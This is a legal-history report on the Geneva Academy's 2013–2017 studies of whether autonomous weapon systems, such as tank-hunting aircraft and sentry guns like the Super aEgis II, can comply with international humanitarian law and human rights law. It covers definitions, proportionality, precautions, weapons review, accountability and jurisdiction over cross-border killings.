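# The Geneva Academy's research on the legality of autonomous weapon systems, 2013 to 2017

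## Who did the research, who paid for it and what it produced

Between 2013 and 2017, researchers at the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights studied whether armies and police forces could lawfully use autonomous weapon systems. Most of the literature uses the term for a system that detects, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once somebody has switched it on, but there is no agreed legal definition. No rule of international law dealt specifically with autonomy in weapons at the time, so the researchers had to work from older, general law written with human soldiers and police officers in mind. They published their answers in two briefings, in November 2014 and May 2017.

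The Geneva Academy is a joint centre of the University of Geneva's law faculty and the Graduate Institute, a postgraduate school of international affairs in the same city. The Academy says it began in 2007. States also meet in Geneva to discuss disarmament treaties, and the researchers wrote with the diplomats at those meetings in mind.

### The debate in 2013 and 2014

In April 2013 Christof Heyns, a South African jurist, put autonomous weapons before the UN Human Rights Council. He was then a Special Rapporteur, an independent expert who reports to the Council, and his subject was unlawful killing. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2013) called on states to impose national moratoria on certain activities connected with what he termed "lethal autonomous robotics". He also wanted a high-level panel to work out a policy for the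 international community. His predecessor, Philip Alston, had asked for an expert group in 2010.

Heyns's case for a pause was largely about timing. Governments able to build such weapons said they had no plans to use them. Heyns replied that states had once used aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance, and had ruled out using them to attack, until the military advantage became clear. He argued that people know too little about a technology's risks to regulate it well before it exists, but that afterwards the available systems and the interests behind them may make regulation impossible. One could accept this argument for deliberating early without believing that the weapons are unlawful. Heyns also had deeper objections, including a doubt that anyone could be held legally responsible for a robot's killings. But he reported the opposite view too, that such machines might make war more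 humane and that rejecting them outright could lead to more deaths.

States took up the subject in May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts or prohibits particular weapons. The United Nations (2014) described the four-day meeting of experts as "the very first step" by states, UN bodies, the Red Cross and non-governmental organisations to examine the weapons' implications, and noted record attendance. Lawyers there disagreed about whether existing law was enough. According to the Arms Control Association, Heyns argued that new legal concepts would be necessary, while Matthew Waxman of Columbia University reported that many states considered existing law a robust framework. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows such meetings, lists Marco Sassòli as the Academy's speaker, on the advantages and problems of autonomous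 weapons compared with other weapons. The Academy published its first briefing six months later.

### Two bodies of law

International humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of war, governs how the parties to an armed conflict fight and whom they must spare. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, take precautions, and call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Within those limits, IHL permits a great deal of killing. A soldier may shoot a sleeping enemy soldier because of that person's membership of the enemy's forces, without anyone having to show that the person was about to do harm.

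International human rights law protects individuals against the power of states, in peace and in war. Its most basic guarantee here is the right to life, which states may not suspend even in an emergency. A police officer who shoots a suspect has to show that lethal force against that person at that moment was absolutely necessary and strictly proportionate. The suspect's membership of a dangerous gang would not be enough. This standard is much stricter than the one that applies to soldiers under IHL, and it is the main reason why the same machine can be lawful under one body of law and unlawful under the other.

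The standard for using force depends on what the person using it is doing. Fighting between the parties to an armed conflict is the conduct of hostilities, where IHL sets the main rules on force. Keeping order is law enforcement, where human rights law sets the main rules. Soldiers may do both in the same war. They are enforcing the law when they break up a riot in an occupied town, but if an enemy unit opens fire on them an hour later, they are engaged in hostilities. Human rights law still applies during hostilities, though IHL may displace some of its requirements. A soldier can usually tell that the situation has changed, but anyone who sends a machine instead needs another way to detect the change.

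### Three definitions and one gun

Heyns adopted a definition shared by the US Department of Defense, which used it in a directive of November 2012, and Human Rights Watch, which wanted a ban and agreed with the Department on little else about these weapons. It covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human ...". The word "further" is important because people still build the weapon, give it its goals and switch it on. The weapon meets the definition if it then needs nothing more from them before it fires.

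The other definitions are easier to follow with the term "the loop", meaning the cycle of decisions that ends in a shot. A person in the loop approves each shot, as the operator of an armed drone does. A person on the loop watches the machine and can stop it. When people are out of the loop, the machine operates by itself. The US definition covers both on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop weapons, since neither needs a person to approve each shot.

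*Autonomous weapon systems under international law* (Weizmann and Costas Trascasas, 2014), the Academy's first briefing, examines only weapons that select and engage targets "without a human override". This excludes any weapon that a human supervisor can still stop.

The second briefing, *Defending the Boundary* (Brehm, 2017), loosely describes an autonomous weapon system as a weapon system with sensors, algorithms and effectors, which are the parts that act on the target. Brehm thought that a tight definition might not be constructive at that stage, because the disagreement went deeper than vocabulary. Some participants in the treaty talks wanted to keep existing weapons out of the discussion, while others thought that much could be learned from mines, torpedoes and automated anti-missile systems about how people lose or keep control of force. Brehm also doubted that anyone could say where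 an autonomous weapon begins and ends, since its sensors and gun may be in different places, connected by software that has no obvious location.

A ship's crew might switch on a gun that shoots down incoming missiles. The gun's radar picks up a fast object, its software classifies the object as a missile, and the barrel turns. A light warns the operator, and the gun fires unless someone presses a stop button within a few seconds.

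This gun is autonomous under the US definition because it can fire without any input from the operator, and the directive classes such weapons as "human-supervised". It is not autonomous under the 2014 definition, because the operator can override it. The gun has all three parts of Brehm's sketch, but she uses the sketch only as a starting point for asking how much control the operator really has.

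Heyns had already identified the weakness in the 2014 test. A machine may decide much faster than a person can react, and the supervisor may not have access to the information behind its decision. If the warning on the ship were cut from a few seconds to a tenth of a second, the supervisor could not press the button in time, and Heyns would then treat the gun as fully autonomous. Anyone applying the phrase "without a human override" has to decide whether a useless override counts. If it does, a manufacturer could take a weapon out of the category by fitting a button that nobody can press in time.

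Heyns also reserved "autonomous" for systems that can function in open, unstructured surroundings. He called a machine "automatic" if, like a household appliance, it operates in a structured and predictable setting. The ship's gun is already an autonomous weapon by the US definition, but by Heyns's it could arguably be automatic, because it faces empty sea and sky. These differences explain why the Academy wrote on the page for its second project, *Autonomous Weapon Systems under International Humanitarian and Human Rights Law*, that autonomous weapons "by some definitions don't yet exist".

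The conclusions of the two briefings therefore cannot simply be combined. Weizmann and Costas Trascasas's conclusions about machines with no override do not automatically hold for a supervised gun. Brehm's conclusions concern the control that people keep over each use of force, and they are also relevant to supervised weapons. She acknowledged that her approach has a drawback, because states that want to regulate a class of weapons have to say which weapons are in it.

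### The two projects and their results

The first project initially covered drones as well as autonomous weapons. Geneva Academy's *Armed Drones and Autonomous Weapon Systems under International Law* lists three researchers, Stuart Casey-Maslen, Milena Costas Trascasas and Nathalie Weizmann, and gives December 2015 as the completion date. The project's only listed publication, Briefing No. 8, appeared thirteen months earlier. Costas Trascasas and Weizmann wrote it. Weizmann was by then at Columbia Law School and wrote in a personal capacity.

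Briefing No. 8 is a 27-page survey with only a few pages on each subject. It covers the law on when one state may use force against another, the law of policing, the IHL rules on attack, legal review of weapons, and responsibility for unlawful killings. Legal review is a state's duty under Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all uses.

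Maya Brehm carried out the second project alone, researching it in 2016 and completing it in May 2017. Her study was more than twice as long as the first and covered a narrower subject. Her running example is a sentry weapon, an armed system that guards a border or perimeter. She tested it mainly against human rights law, with particular attention to judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. She observed that scholars had concentrated on the IHL rules for attacks, probably because they pictured these weapons in battle and because the CCW talks dealt only with warfare. There was less work on human rights law, though Brehm cited earlier studies by Heyns, by Amnesty International, and by Human Rights Watch with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. She wrote that a full account of how IHL and human rights law fit together was beyond the scope of her study.

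| Date | Meeting or publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | Expert meeting with the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) | Armed drones and autonomous weapons under international law |
| June 2014 | Expert meeting | Legal review of new weapons |
| November 2014 | Briefing No. 8, by Weizmann and Costas Trascasas, 27 pages | Survey of the law on autonomous weapons |
| May 2017 | Briefing No. 9, by Brehm, 71 pages | Limits under IHL and human rights law, with a sentry weapon as the example |
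| 2017 | Research brief, by Brehm, 5 pages | Main findings of Briefing No. 9, for policy makers and advocacy groups |
| 13 November 2017 | Side event at the CCW talks | Limits that international law places on autonomous weapons |

Brehm timed her briefing for the treaty talks. In the Geneva Academy's launch announcement of 9 May 2017, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, she pointed out that states had just set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts under the CCW, and urged the group to write a requirement of meaningful human control into law. The group first met from 13 to 17 November 2017, according to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting*, and the Academy held its side event over lunch on the opening day.

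The programme in the Geneva Academy's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) paired Brehm with Dustin A. Lewis of Harvard Law School, who had written *War-Algorithm Accountability* (August 2016) with Gabriella Blum and Naz Modirzadeh. Nikolas Stürchler, head of the section for IHL and international criminal justice at the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, moderated.

### The Swiss money and the author's own position

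Stürchler's department also paid for the research. In the acknowledgement, Brehm thanked it for supporting the Academy's work on the issue, without stating the amount. According to a disclaimer beside the acknowledgement, the briefing is Brehm's own work and its views are not necessarily those of the project's supporters or of the people who commented on drafts.

Switzerland funded the study and had its own position in the CCW talks. In March 2016 it submitted a working paper there that argued for a "compliance-based" approach, which starts from existing legal obligations. Brehm cited that paper. Switzerland also helped to present the study to the other delegations. It therefore had an interest in the subject, although nothing in the briefing suggests that the department steered the study's conclusions.

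Brehm's own commitments probably matter more to a reader, and she was open about them. She counted herself among the commentators who see autonomous weapons as part of a wider trend towards automated killing, doubt that their arrival is inevitable and regard a preventive ban as one way to shape the technology. By November 2017 the Academy was describing her as an adviser to Article 36, an advocacy organisation named after the treaty article on weapons reviews. Her sources include Article 36's 2013 memorandum on human control. She argues for a position in the briefing, and it is best to read it that way, though this does not make her legal reasoning wrong.

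### The Academy's other work on weapons and force

Both projects grew out of a larger programme on weapons law. In December 2012 the Academy started the Weapons Law Encyclopedia, an online reference work for non-specialists, with money from the Swiss department and the Austrian foreign ministry. The Graduate Institute's *Geneva Academy Launches Weapons Law Encyclopaedia* (2014) dates its public launch to 2 December 2013, the same month as the expert meeting with UNIDIR. Brehm also carried out this project. Geneva Academy's *Weapons Law Encyclopedia* explains that it was needed because no treaty specifically regulates most of the weapons that soldiers and police officers commonly use, and because the implications of human rights law for these weapons were "as yet, ill-understood". Brehm's 2017 briefing examines, for one new technology, the legal questions that the encyclopedia covered for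 weapons in general. The Academy last updated the encyclopedia in 2017 and has since taken it offline.

The other connection is Casey-Maslen, who was the Academy's Head of Research during the first project. TSM Worldwide's *Gun Rights Advocates and Defense and Firearms Industry Legal Specialists Should Attend*, a consultancy's notice of the Academy's August 2014 course on weapons law, gives him that title. His publications cover the overlap between weapons and policing, which Brehm later built on. Geneva Academy's *Stuart Casey-Maslen* lists *Weapons under International Human Rights Law* (which he edited), a joint commentary on the Arms Trade Treaty, and a 2016 Academy study of police use of force and the right to life. He is now the Academy's head of scientific projects and leads Arms TRACK, a service that, according to Geneva Academy's *Launch of Arms TRACK*, assesses weapons and the conduct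 of the forces that import them. The Academy returned to autonomous weapons in August 2024 with a research brief by Leif Monnett on the risks of their spread.

### Christof Heyns and the Academy

Several documents connect Heyns with Casey-Maslen personally. Heyns directed the Institute for International and Comparative Law in Africa at the University of Pretoria. The institute's page on his UN mandate, *Appointment of mandate holder Christof Heyns*, lists "Stuart Maslen (United Kingdom/Pretoria)" among the mandate's part-time researchers, without giving dates for his work. In the acknowledgements of a book on unlawful killings by Alston and Heyns, Heyns wrote that he was indebted to the expertise that his "colleague Stuart Maslen" had shared "on a constant basis". The Centre of Governance and Human Rights at Cambridge describes the book as drawing on the years from 2004 to 2016, when first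 Alston and then Heyns held the mandate.

Heyns also wrote the foreword to Casey-Maslen's book *The Right to Life under International Law*, and the two wrote an article on less-lethal weapons with a third author, according to Just Security's *Christof Heyns*. A biography on the website of the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln describes Casey-Maslen as an honorary professor at the Centre for Human Rights at Heyns's university. When Heyns died, the Geneva Academy published a notice mourning him.

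That is good evidence of a long working relationship between two people, one of whom belonged to the first Geneva project's team, but much weaker evidence about the project itself. In his 2013 report, Heyns thanked four assistants and the two universities that had each hosted an expert consultation, the European University Institute and New York University. He did not mention the Academy. The published summary of the December 2013 meeting does not list participants, so it does not show whether Heyns attended. Brehm cited his UN reports and his 2016 article on autonomous weapons in policing, but almost anyone writing on the subject would have done so. He is not among the six people she thanked for comments on her draft.

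## Whether autonomous weapons could obey the law of war

The Academy and UNIDIR held their expert meeting in Divonne, France, from 3 to 5 December 2013. The discussions were confidential, and the published summary does not attribute opinions to anyone. Many of the experts doubted that autonomous weapons could ever tell civilians from fighters, or judge whether an attack would do too much harm to civilians. They did not think that a human "in the loop" would be enough to ensure meaningful control. They were split over whether states should ban the weapons pre-emptively.

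People who share all of the experts' doubts could still disagree about a ban. A weapon that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier is plainly unfit for a crowded street, but it might not endanger civilians in a place where there are none. A lawyer therefore has to take the rules one at a time and work out what a machine would have to judge to comply with each, as Weizmann and Costas Trascasas did in the 2014 briefing.

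They also surveyed the rules on force between states, where autonomy makes little difference. A state may use force on another's territory with the other state's consent, with UN Security Council authorisation or in self-defence, and these conditions are the same for any weapon. An invasion with autonomous aircraft would be as unlawful as one with crewed aircraft.

### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

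In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which concluded that fully autonomous weapons appeared incapable of following the main rules of IHL and that governments should ban them. Michael Schmitt, who chaired the international law department at the US Naval War College, replied sharply in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), accusing the report of confusing two sets of rules. Some rules make a weapon unlawful in itself. Biological weapons, for example, are unlawful even when an army uses them only against enemy troops. Other rules govern how a weapon is used, so a soldier who shoots a civilian with a rifle breaks the law even though the rifle is a lawful weapon. Schmitt accepted that some autonomous weapons might be unlawful in themselves but denied that all of them would be, and he wanted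 lawyers to judge each weapon and each use of it individually.

Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, illustrated the point with the Scud, the inaccurate missile that Iraq launched during the Gulf War of 1990–91. Iraq could lawfully have fired Scuds at troops in open desert. It broke the law when it fired them towards cities, because the missiles could not reliably hit the military targets there. On this reasoning, a weapon is indiscriminate by nature only if an army could not aim it properly in any of the circumstances for which it is intended. An autonomous weapon built to attack people in cities would therefore be unlawful from the start if it could not tell civilians from combatants.

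This argument is a good answer to the claim that existing law already forbids every autonomous weapon. It is a weaker argument against a new treaty, since states can ban a weapon that has some lawful uses, as they did with anti-personnel mines. Schmitt also thought a ban premature because no fully autonomous weapon had moved beyond the design stage. That reason now looks dated, since autonomous weapons are now part of armed conflict according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). However, the ICRC uses a wider definition than Schmitt did, which includes mines and supervised anti-missile guns.

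### Distinction

The rule of distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. Suppose an army has a small aircraft that patrols an area marked on a map, searches for tanks by their shape and heat, and dives on any it finds. Once it is in the air, nobody approves its strikes or can call it back.

The aircraft easily passes this test over open desert with no civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher used almost the same case, an attack on a tank formation in a remote desert, to argue that even a weapon that cannot recognise civilians could be lawful in the right place. They added that the army must be able to confine the weapon to the area, and arguably also to limit how long it operates, because few places stay empty of civilians permanently.

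In a town, an autonomous aircraft has to avoid mistaking a bulldozer for a tank, but a tank is still easy to classify. Lawyers call it a military objective by nature because its whole purpose is military. A house becomes a military objective only through its use, for instance when soldiers fire from its windows, and it may lose that status when they leave. The ICRC considers machines badly suited to such judgements, which depend on context, because machines match what their sensors detect against a general profile of a target.

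Judging whether a person is a lawful target is even harder. Civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. A man carrying a rifle might be a fighter or a farmer guarding his animals. Under Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, attackers must also spare anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender or is too badly wounded to fight, provided that the person does nothing hostile and does not try to escape.

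Suppose the crew of a tank in the desert see the aircraft coming, stop, climb out and raise their hands. There are still no civilians within fifty kilometres, but the aircraft cannot recognise that the crew are surrendering. They are no longer lawful targets, although their empty tank still is. The desert example shows only that a weapon can be harmless to civilians without being able to recognise them, and leaves open what happens to soldiers who surrender.

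Schmitt and Thurnher would probably reply that IHL already forbids attacks on people who have surrendered, and that human pilots fire at targets beyond visual range without anyone calling their weapons unlawful. Article 41 makes some allowance for such pilots, because it protects only people whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as out of the fight. A pilot who could not have seen a person's raised hands has not broken the rule. It is less clear that an army should get the same allowance after choosing to send a machine that could not recognise raised hands at any distance.

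Article 50 of the same Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt. Schmitt and Thurnher did not think that just any doubt was enough to trigger this rule, and proposed that a machine should hold fire when a reasonable human attacker with the same information would hesitate. Its software might lower the probability that a person is a combatant if the person is the size of a child, and raise it if the person fires a weapon. Somebody would still have to choose the level of doubt at which the machine holds fire. Schmitt and Thurnher would allow more doubt on an active battlefield than in a quiet area, and would also consider the target's military value and the safety of the attacker's own forces. Article 50 does not mention these factors, so a stricter lawyer would allow less doubt.

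Marco Sassòli, the Geneva law professor who spoke for the Academy at the May 2014 treaty meeting, was more hopeful about machines than most of the experts at Divonne. In *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, Sassòli (2014) wrote that he had seen people commit many violations in real wars. He argued that a robot does not hate, tire or fear for its life, so it can wait until the last moment before it fires. He also thought it more reasonable to expect compliance from an engineer in a peaceful workplace than from a soldier under fire.

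People under stress can make terrible mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. Schmitt and Thurnher cited this case and that of two American helicopters that American fighter pilots destroyed over Iraq in 1994 after flying past for a close look. Both cases count against the idea that a human decision is always safer. They are much weaker evidence that a machine would have done better, because measuring an aircraft's altitude is far simpler than working out who is on board.

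### Proportionality

An attack on a lawful target can still be unlawful. Attackers must not go ahead if they expect the harm to civilians and civilian objects to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Lawyers judge this by what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand. If a commander reasonably expects five civilian deaths and the strike unforeseeably kills fifteen, lawyers ask whether five would have been excessive.

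In the desert, the tank-hunting aircraft can attack without a proportionality assessment because no civilian harm is expected. The surrendering crew does not change this, because the rule as written counts only civilians. In the town, the aircraft finds a tank parked against a block of flats. To comply with the rule, a person or a machine has to estimate how many residents the explosion would kill, decide how much destroying the tank is worth, and compare the two.

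Armies already have a method for the first estimate. American forces use a procedure based on the weapon's accuracy and blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the likelihood that people are inside. Schmitt and Thurnher had no doubt that a machine could do something similar. But the procedure only determines how senior the officer approving the strike must be, and that officer still has to weigh the military advantage.

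The military advantage of destroying a target changes over the course of a war. Destroying a command post may justify five civilian deaths at the start of a campaign but not when the enemy is close to defeat. Destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops brings more advantage than destroying one far from the front. Schmitt and Thurnher suggested that people could set a limit before launch, and thought that one civilian death per tank would generally be reasonable in a high-intensity war. A more advanced weapon might raise its own limit if it found tanks massed together, or lower it for a tank driving away from the battle. If even one civilian death would be too many, the commander should not launch a weapon with a fixed limit.

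Human Rights Watch had objected that no programmer could reproduce the human judgement that proportionality requires. Schmitt and Thurnher replied that the law holds people to a standard of reasonableness, and that people would still make the judgement, but earlier. Sassòli went further and argued that programming could make proportionality more objective. IHL has no agreed definition of "excessive", and commanders rely on experience and good faith. To program a machine, people would need to agree on criteria and write them down.

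The most attractive argument for autonomous weapons is Sassòli's, that a written limit would give a court something to examine. But if the people who chose the limit were wrong, the weapons would repeat the same mistake in every strike. The hard part is getting states to agree on a limit. Sassòli explains what would be gained if they did, but gives little reason to expect that they will.

The ICRC objects instead that IHL requires human beings to make these decisions, and that they cannot hand them to a machine, however capable. Because users of an autonomous weapon do not know exactly what it will hit, or when, they must assess in advance every strike it could make, over the whole area and for as long as it is active. They can do this only within strict limits. The commander who sends the aircraft over the town for six hours would have to consider the block of flats at noon, when it may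 be half empty, and again in the evening, when the residents come home.

Schmitt and Thurnher were closer to this position than their rhetoric suggests. They too left the decision to the person who programs or launches the weapon, and warned that the decision becomes less reasonable the longer the weapon flies after the last human adjustment. The remaining disagreement is about how often a commander could make it responsibly, and whether states need a new treaty to set the limits.

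### Precautions in attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I also requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military needs.

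Before releasing the aircraft over the desert, the army might have to send a surveillance drone to check for nomads or aid convoys. Schmitt and Thurnher used a similar example, and added that the check would not be feasible if the risk to the drone outweighed the benefit or if the drone was needed more elsewhere. In the town, the army would have to consider other weapons, and use a missile guided by a human operator if that would kill fewer civilians with no real harm to the mission or risk to the operator.

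Schmitt and Thurnher regarded this duty as the key to the whole controversy because it could also favour autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon with better sensors might sometimes be the least harmful one available. If a treaty had banned it, the army could lawfully use the cruder alternative, and more civilians would die. The argument is valid, but it depends on the autonomous weapon performing better in practice, and in 2013 they could describe only features that such a weapon might one day have.

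The duty to cancel causes the most trouble for a weapon that nobody can recall. A cruise missile may also fly for a long time after launch, but towards a target that a person has chosen. The tank-hunting aircraft selects its own target, perhaps hours after anyone last looked at the area. If the crew climb out with their hands up, or a school bus stops next to the tank in the town, the attack will go ahead unless the aircraft detects this and breaks off.

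### Reviewing a weapon before use

A state must carry out its Article 36 review while studying, developing, acquiring or adopting the weapon. Each state reviews its own weapons, since the article does not set up an outside inspector. Reviewers look at the weapon's normal or expected use and need not consider every possible misuse. They would therefore ask whether the aircraft can reliably find tanks where it is meant to be used, and would usually leave the proportionality of a particular strike to the commander.

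Lawyers dispute whether the duty binds states outside the Protocol, such as the United States. It would if it had become customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. Schmitt and Thurnher believed that the duty to review new weapons had become customary, though they acknowledged that others considered this unsettled. They also acknowledged that there was no consensus about new methods of warfare, such as using a swarm of autonomous weapons to besiege a town. They thought that states outside the Protocol need only complete the review before using a weapon. The dispute had limited practical effect for the United States, because US policy in 2013 already required two reviews of certain autonomous weapons, one before formal development and another before fielding.

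Testing is a bigger problem. Engineers can fire an artillery shell many times and measure where it lands, but an autonomous weapon's behaviour depends on what it encounters, and no test range can reproduce every street, weather condition and enemy trick. A weapon that keeps learning after its release is even harder to assess, because the version in the field may no longer be the one that reviewers approved. Schmitt and Thurnher held that any significant modification requires a new review, but it is unclear who would order one when the weapon has modified itself. The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit weapons whose behaviour people cannot adequately understand, predict or explain, and warns that some may already be indiscriminate by nature.

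Weizmann and Costas Trascasas read an exemption in the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions as the only treaty provision at the time that set conditions for lawful autonomous weapons. The convention bans weapons that scatter small bombs over a wide area. It exempts a munition with fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, can "detect and engage a single target object", and has electronic mechanisms to destroy and deactivate itself. An artillery shell that releases two such submunitions over a column of tanks would qualify.

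The exemption is an interesting precedent because states agreed on features that engineers can check: number, weight, target selection and a way of making duds safe. But it exempts these munitions from only one ban, and an army that uses them must still obey every other rule of IHL. Whether it was the only such provision depends on how autonomous weapons are defined. The ICRC regards mines as crude autonomous weapons, and states had placed conditions on mines long before 2008.

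### Who answers for an unlawful killing

If the aircraft destroys a school bus, the victims' families will want to know who is responsible. The 2014 briefing covers four ways to establish responsibility: the criminal responsibility of individuals, the responsibility of companies, the responsibility of states, and civil claims for damages.

Schmitt and Thurnher pointed out that anyone who programs a weapon to commit a war crime is guilty of one. So is an operator who knowingly releases a weapon that cannot recognise civilians in a place where they mix with fighters. Commanders are also liable if they knew or should have known of the crime and did nothing. Individual responsibility is harder to establish when everybody acted in good faith. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, but the programmer may have finished work years earlier without knowing where the army would use the weapon,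 and the operator may have had good reason to think the road was clear. If nobody could have predicted the aircraft's behaviour, a prosecutor will struggle to show that any one person foresaw the deaths.

The other routes also have gaps. The International Criminal Court cannot try companies, so a case against the manufacturer would depend on national law, and a prosecutor may again have to prove what the company's staff knew. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do even if nobody proves an individual's guilt, but usually another state has to bring the claim, and nobody goes to prison. A civil claim for negligence or a defective product needs less proof of intent, but the families may live in a poor country on the other side of the war, and the army and the manufacturer hold the evidence.

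Heyns argued in his 2013 report that if the nature of a weapon makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible for its effects, its use is unlawful. Schmitt and Thurnher rejected the premise, because a person always decides how to program the weapon and when to launch it. They were right that autonomy does not remove responsibility, but their examples all involve people who were clearly at fault, and Heyns was worried about deaths for which no one is at fault. Such deaths also occur with ordinary weapons, when a careful soldier makes an honest mistake and nobody is punished under IHL. Heyns's argument therefore succeeds only if autonomous weapons would make these deaths much more common, which is plausible for unpredictable machines but doubtful for a simple one in an empty desert.

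Heyns also listed possible remedies. States could assign responsibility to a named person before each use, or divide it among the people involved. They could fit the weapons with recorders and review the footage after every lethal strike. They could amend the rules on command responsibility to cover machines, and rely more on state responsibility. Recorders look easiest to adopt, and would help with all four routes. Naming a responsible person in advance is more awkward because, although it guarantees a defendant, it could mean punishing someone for an event nobody could have foreseen.

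### Where lawful use is plausible

Weizmann and Costas Trascasas concluded that an army could plausibly use an autonomous weapon lawfully in a static, uncluttered setting, but that doing so among civilians would be much harder. Military practice has largely matched this. The ICRC reported in 2026 that armies typically use these weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent, and that human operators supervise almost all of them and can intervene. It also warned that these limits on places and targets were loosening. The briefing gives little reassurance about that trend, because its conclusion depends on the setting being uncluttered and very little on what the weapon can do.

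## Which body of law governs an armed sentry robot

Schmitt and Thurnher, Sassòli and most other early writers asked whether an autonomous weapon could comply with international humanitarian law (IHL). Brehm first asked whether IHL governs the shot at all. When a sentry robot fires at a man climbing a fence, the shot could be part of a war or of border policing. She treated law enforcement rules as the default, so a state that wants to rely on the looser rules of war needs a reason to apply them.

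### Why a sentry weapon

By choosing the sentry weapon, Brehm tested one of the best cases for autonomous weapons. Most commentators disliked the idea of a machine that hunts people over unlimited territory, but supporters presented a gun that guards a line as defensive, limited and therefore acceptable. Sentry weapons also guard places such as fences, checkpoints and military camps, which lawyers already knew a good deal about in 2017, when nobody knew what future autonomous weapons would look like.

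Guarding a border can also involve both warfare and policing. In June 2015 a North Korean soldier defected by walking across the Demilitarized Zone, the strip that separates the two Koreas. A sentry gun programmed to treat every crossing as an attack would have shot him.

One of Brehm's examples, the Super aEgis II, stood in that zone. Its manufacturer, DoDaam, advertised that it could detect people 3 kilometres away by day and 2.2 kilometres away at night. Buyers could fit a heavy machine gun, a grenade launcher or a launcher for surface-to-air missiles. The operator marked out an area for the system to scan, and it could give a warning before an attack. The original version could fire automatically, but customers were uneasy about this, and by 2017 a human operator had to unlock the gun before it could fire. DoDaam's engineers regarded this requirement as temporary. According to Brehm,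 no sentry system in use at the time selected and attacked targets without direct human intervention.

Unlocking the gun could mean approving a shot at one visible target, or it could mean switching on an autonomous weapon, if the operator leaves the gun unlocked and unattended overnight.

The press had reported the same model at three airbases in the United Arab Emirates, the royal palace in Abu Dhabi and an armoury in Qatar, as well as at airports, power plants and pipelines elsewhere. The gun's design does not determine which law applies, because firing it to guard the palace in peacetime would be policing, while firing it to guard an airbase during a war might not be.

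### Human rights duties abroad

A human rights treaty obliges a state to protect people within its jurisdiction, which usually means people on its territory. If a sentry gun on one side of a border kills a farmer on the other, the farmer's family can complain to the treaty's court or committee only if the farmer was within the jurisdiction of the state that installed the gun. Unwritten customary law protects life in almost the same way and binds all states, so the dispute is largely about whether the family can bring a complaint anywhere.

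The European Court of Human Rights has recognised exceptions where a state controls a foreign area or has a person in its power, for instance after an arrest. Its decisions are hard to reconcile. In 2001 it held that people bombed by NATO states were not within those states' jurisdiction. In 2007 it accepted that Turkey had jurisdiction over people its helicopters had killed near the Iranian border, whichever side they were on. In 2014 it found that a man's death at a checkpoint in Iraq fell within the jurisdiction of the Netherlands, which had taken responsibility for security in that area. Dutch soldiers did not man the checkpoint, but some were present, and their government said they were there to observe and advise. The case therefore does not settle whether the farmer's family could establish jurisdiction if the gun had no soldiers beside it.

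Remote killing is hard to fit into these categories. Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer, thought that the Court's reasoning would exclude drone strikes, since the attacking state controls neither the area nor the person. Nils Melzer argued that a state with enough power to carry out a targeted killing has enough power to be held responsible for it. But he was writing about people whom a state has individually selected, whereas a sentry gun fires at anything that matches a pattern. Frederik Rosén saw long surveillance combined with instant firepower as a form of control. Brehm doubted that this applied easily to a machine, because its operators may not see or know whom it selects.

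Brehm nevertheless concluded that the state should owe human rights duties to everyone within the gun's range. Some lawyers already argued that mass surveillance alone could create jurisdiction, and people whom a machine both watches and may shoot have a stronger claim. She also argued that a state could otherwise escape its duties by taking its own staff out of the decision to shoot. Brehm called the case for jurisdiction compelling but the law uncertain. That seems fair, since her point about escaping duties concerns what the law should be more than what the courts had decided.

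The law has since moved towards her position. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, extended its reading of jurisdiction to people abroad whose right to life a state affects in a "direct and reasonably foreseeable manner". *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018) points out that the test has changed from power over a person to power over that person's enjoyment of the right. The new test easily covers the farmer. Heyns and Yuval Shany, who both sat on the Committee at the time, told Just Security that it covers situations beyond the European Court's two exceptions, and that the Committee had already applied it to American drone strikes in 2014. However, the Committee's comments do not bind states, and the United States denies that the Covenant applies abroad.

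The European Court of Human Rights has been less consistent. In an earlier case about the 2008 war between Georgia and Russia, it held that a state has no jurisdiction during active fighting because nobody controls an area in such chaos. Its judgment in *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025) narrowed that exception. According to *The Judgment in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (Khachatryan, 2025), the judges found that Russia's strategically planned attacks were "wholly at odds with any notion of chaos" and brought the victims within Russia's jurisdiction. Britain and France had asked the Court to require territorial control or physical custody, and Britain warned that anything broader would expose battlefield decisions to unlimited judicial scrutiny.

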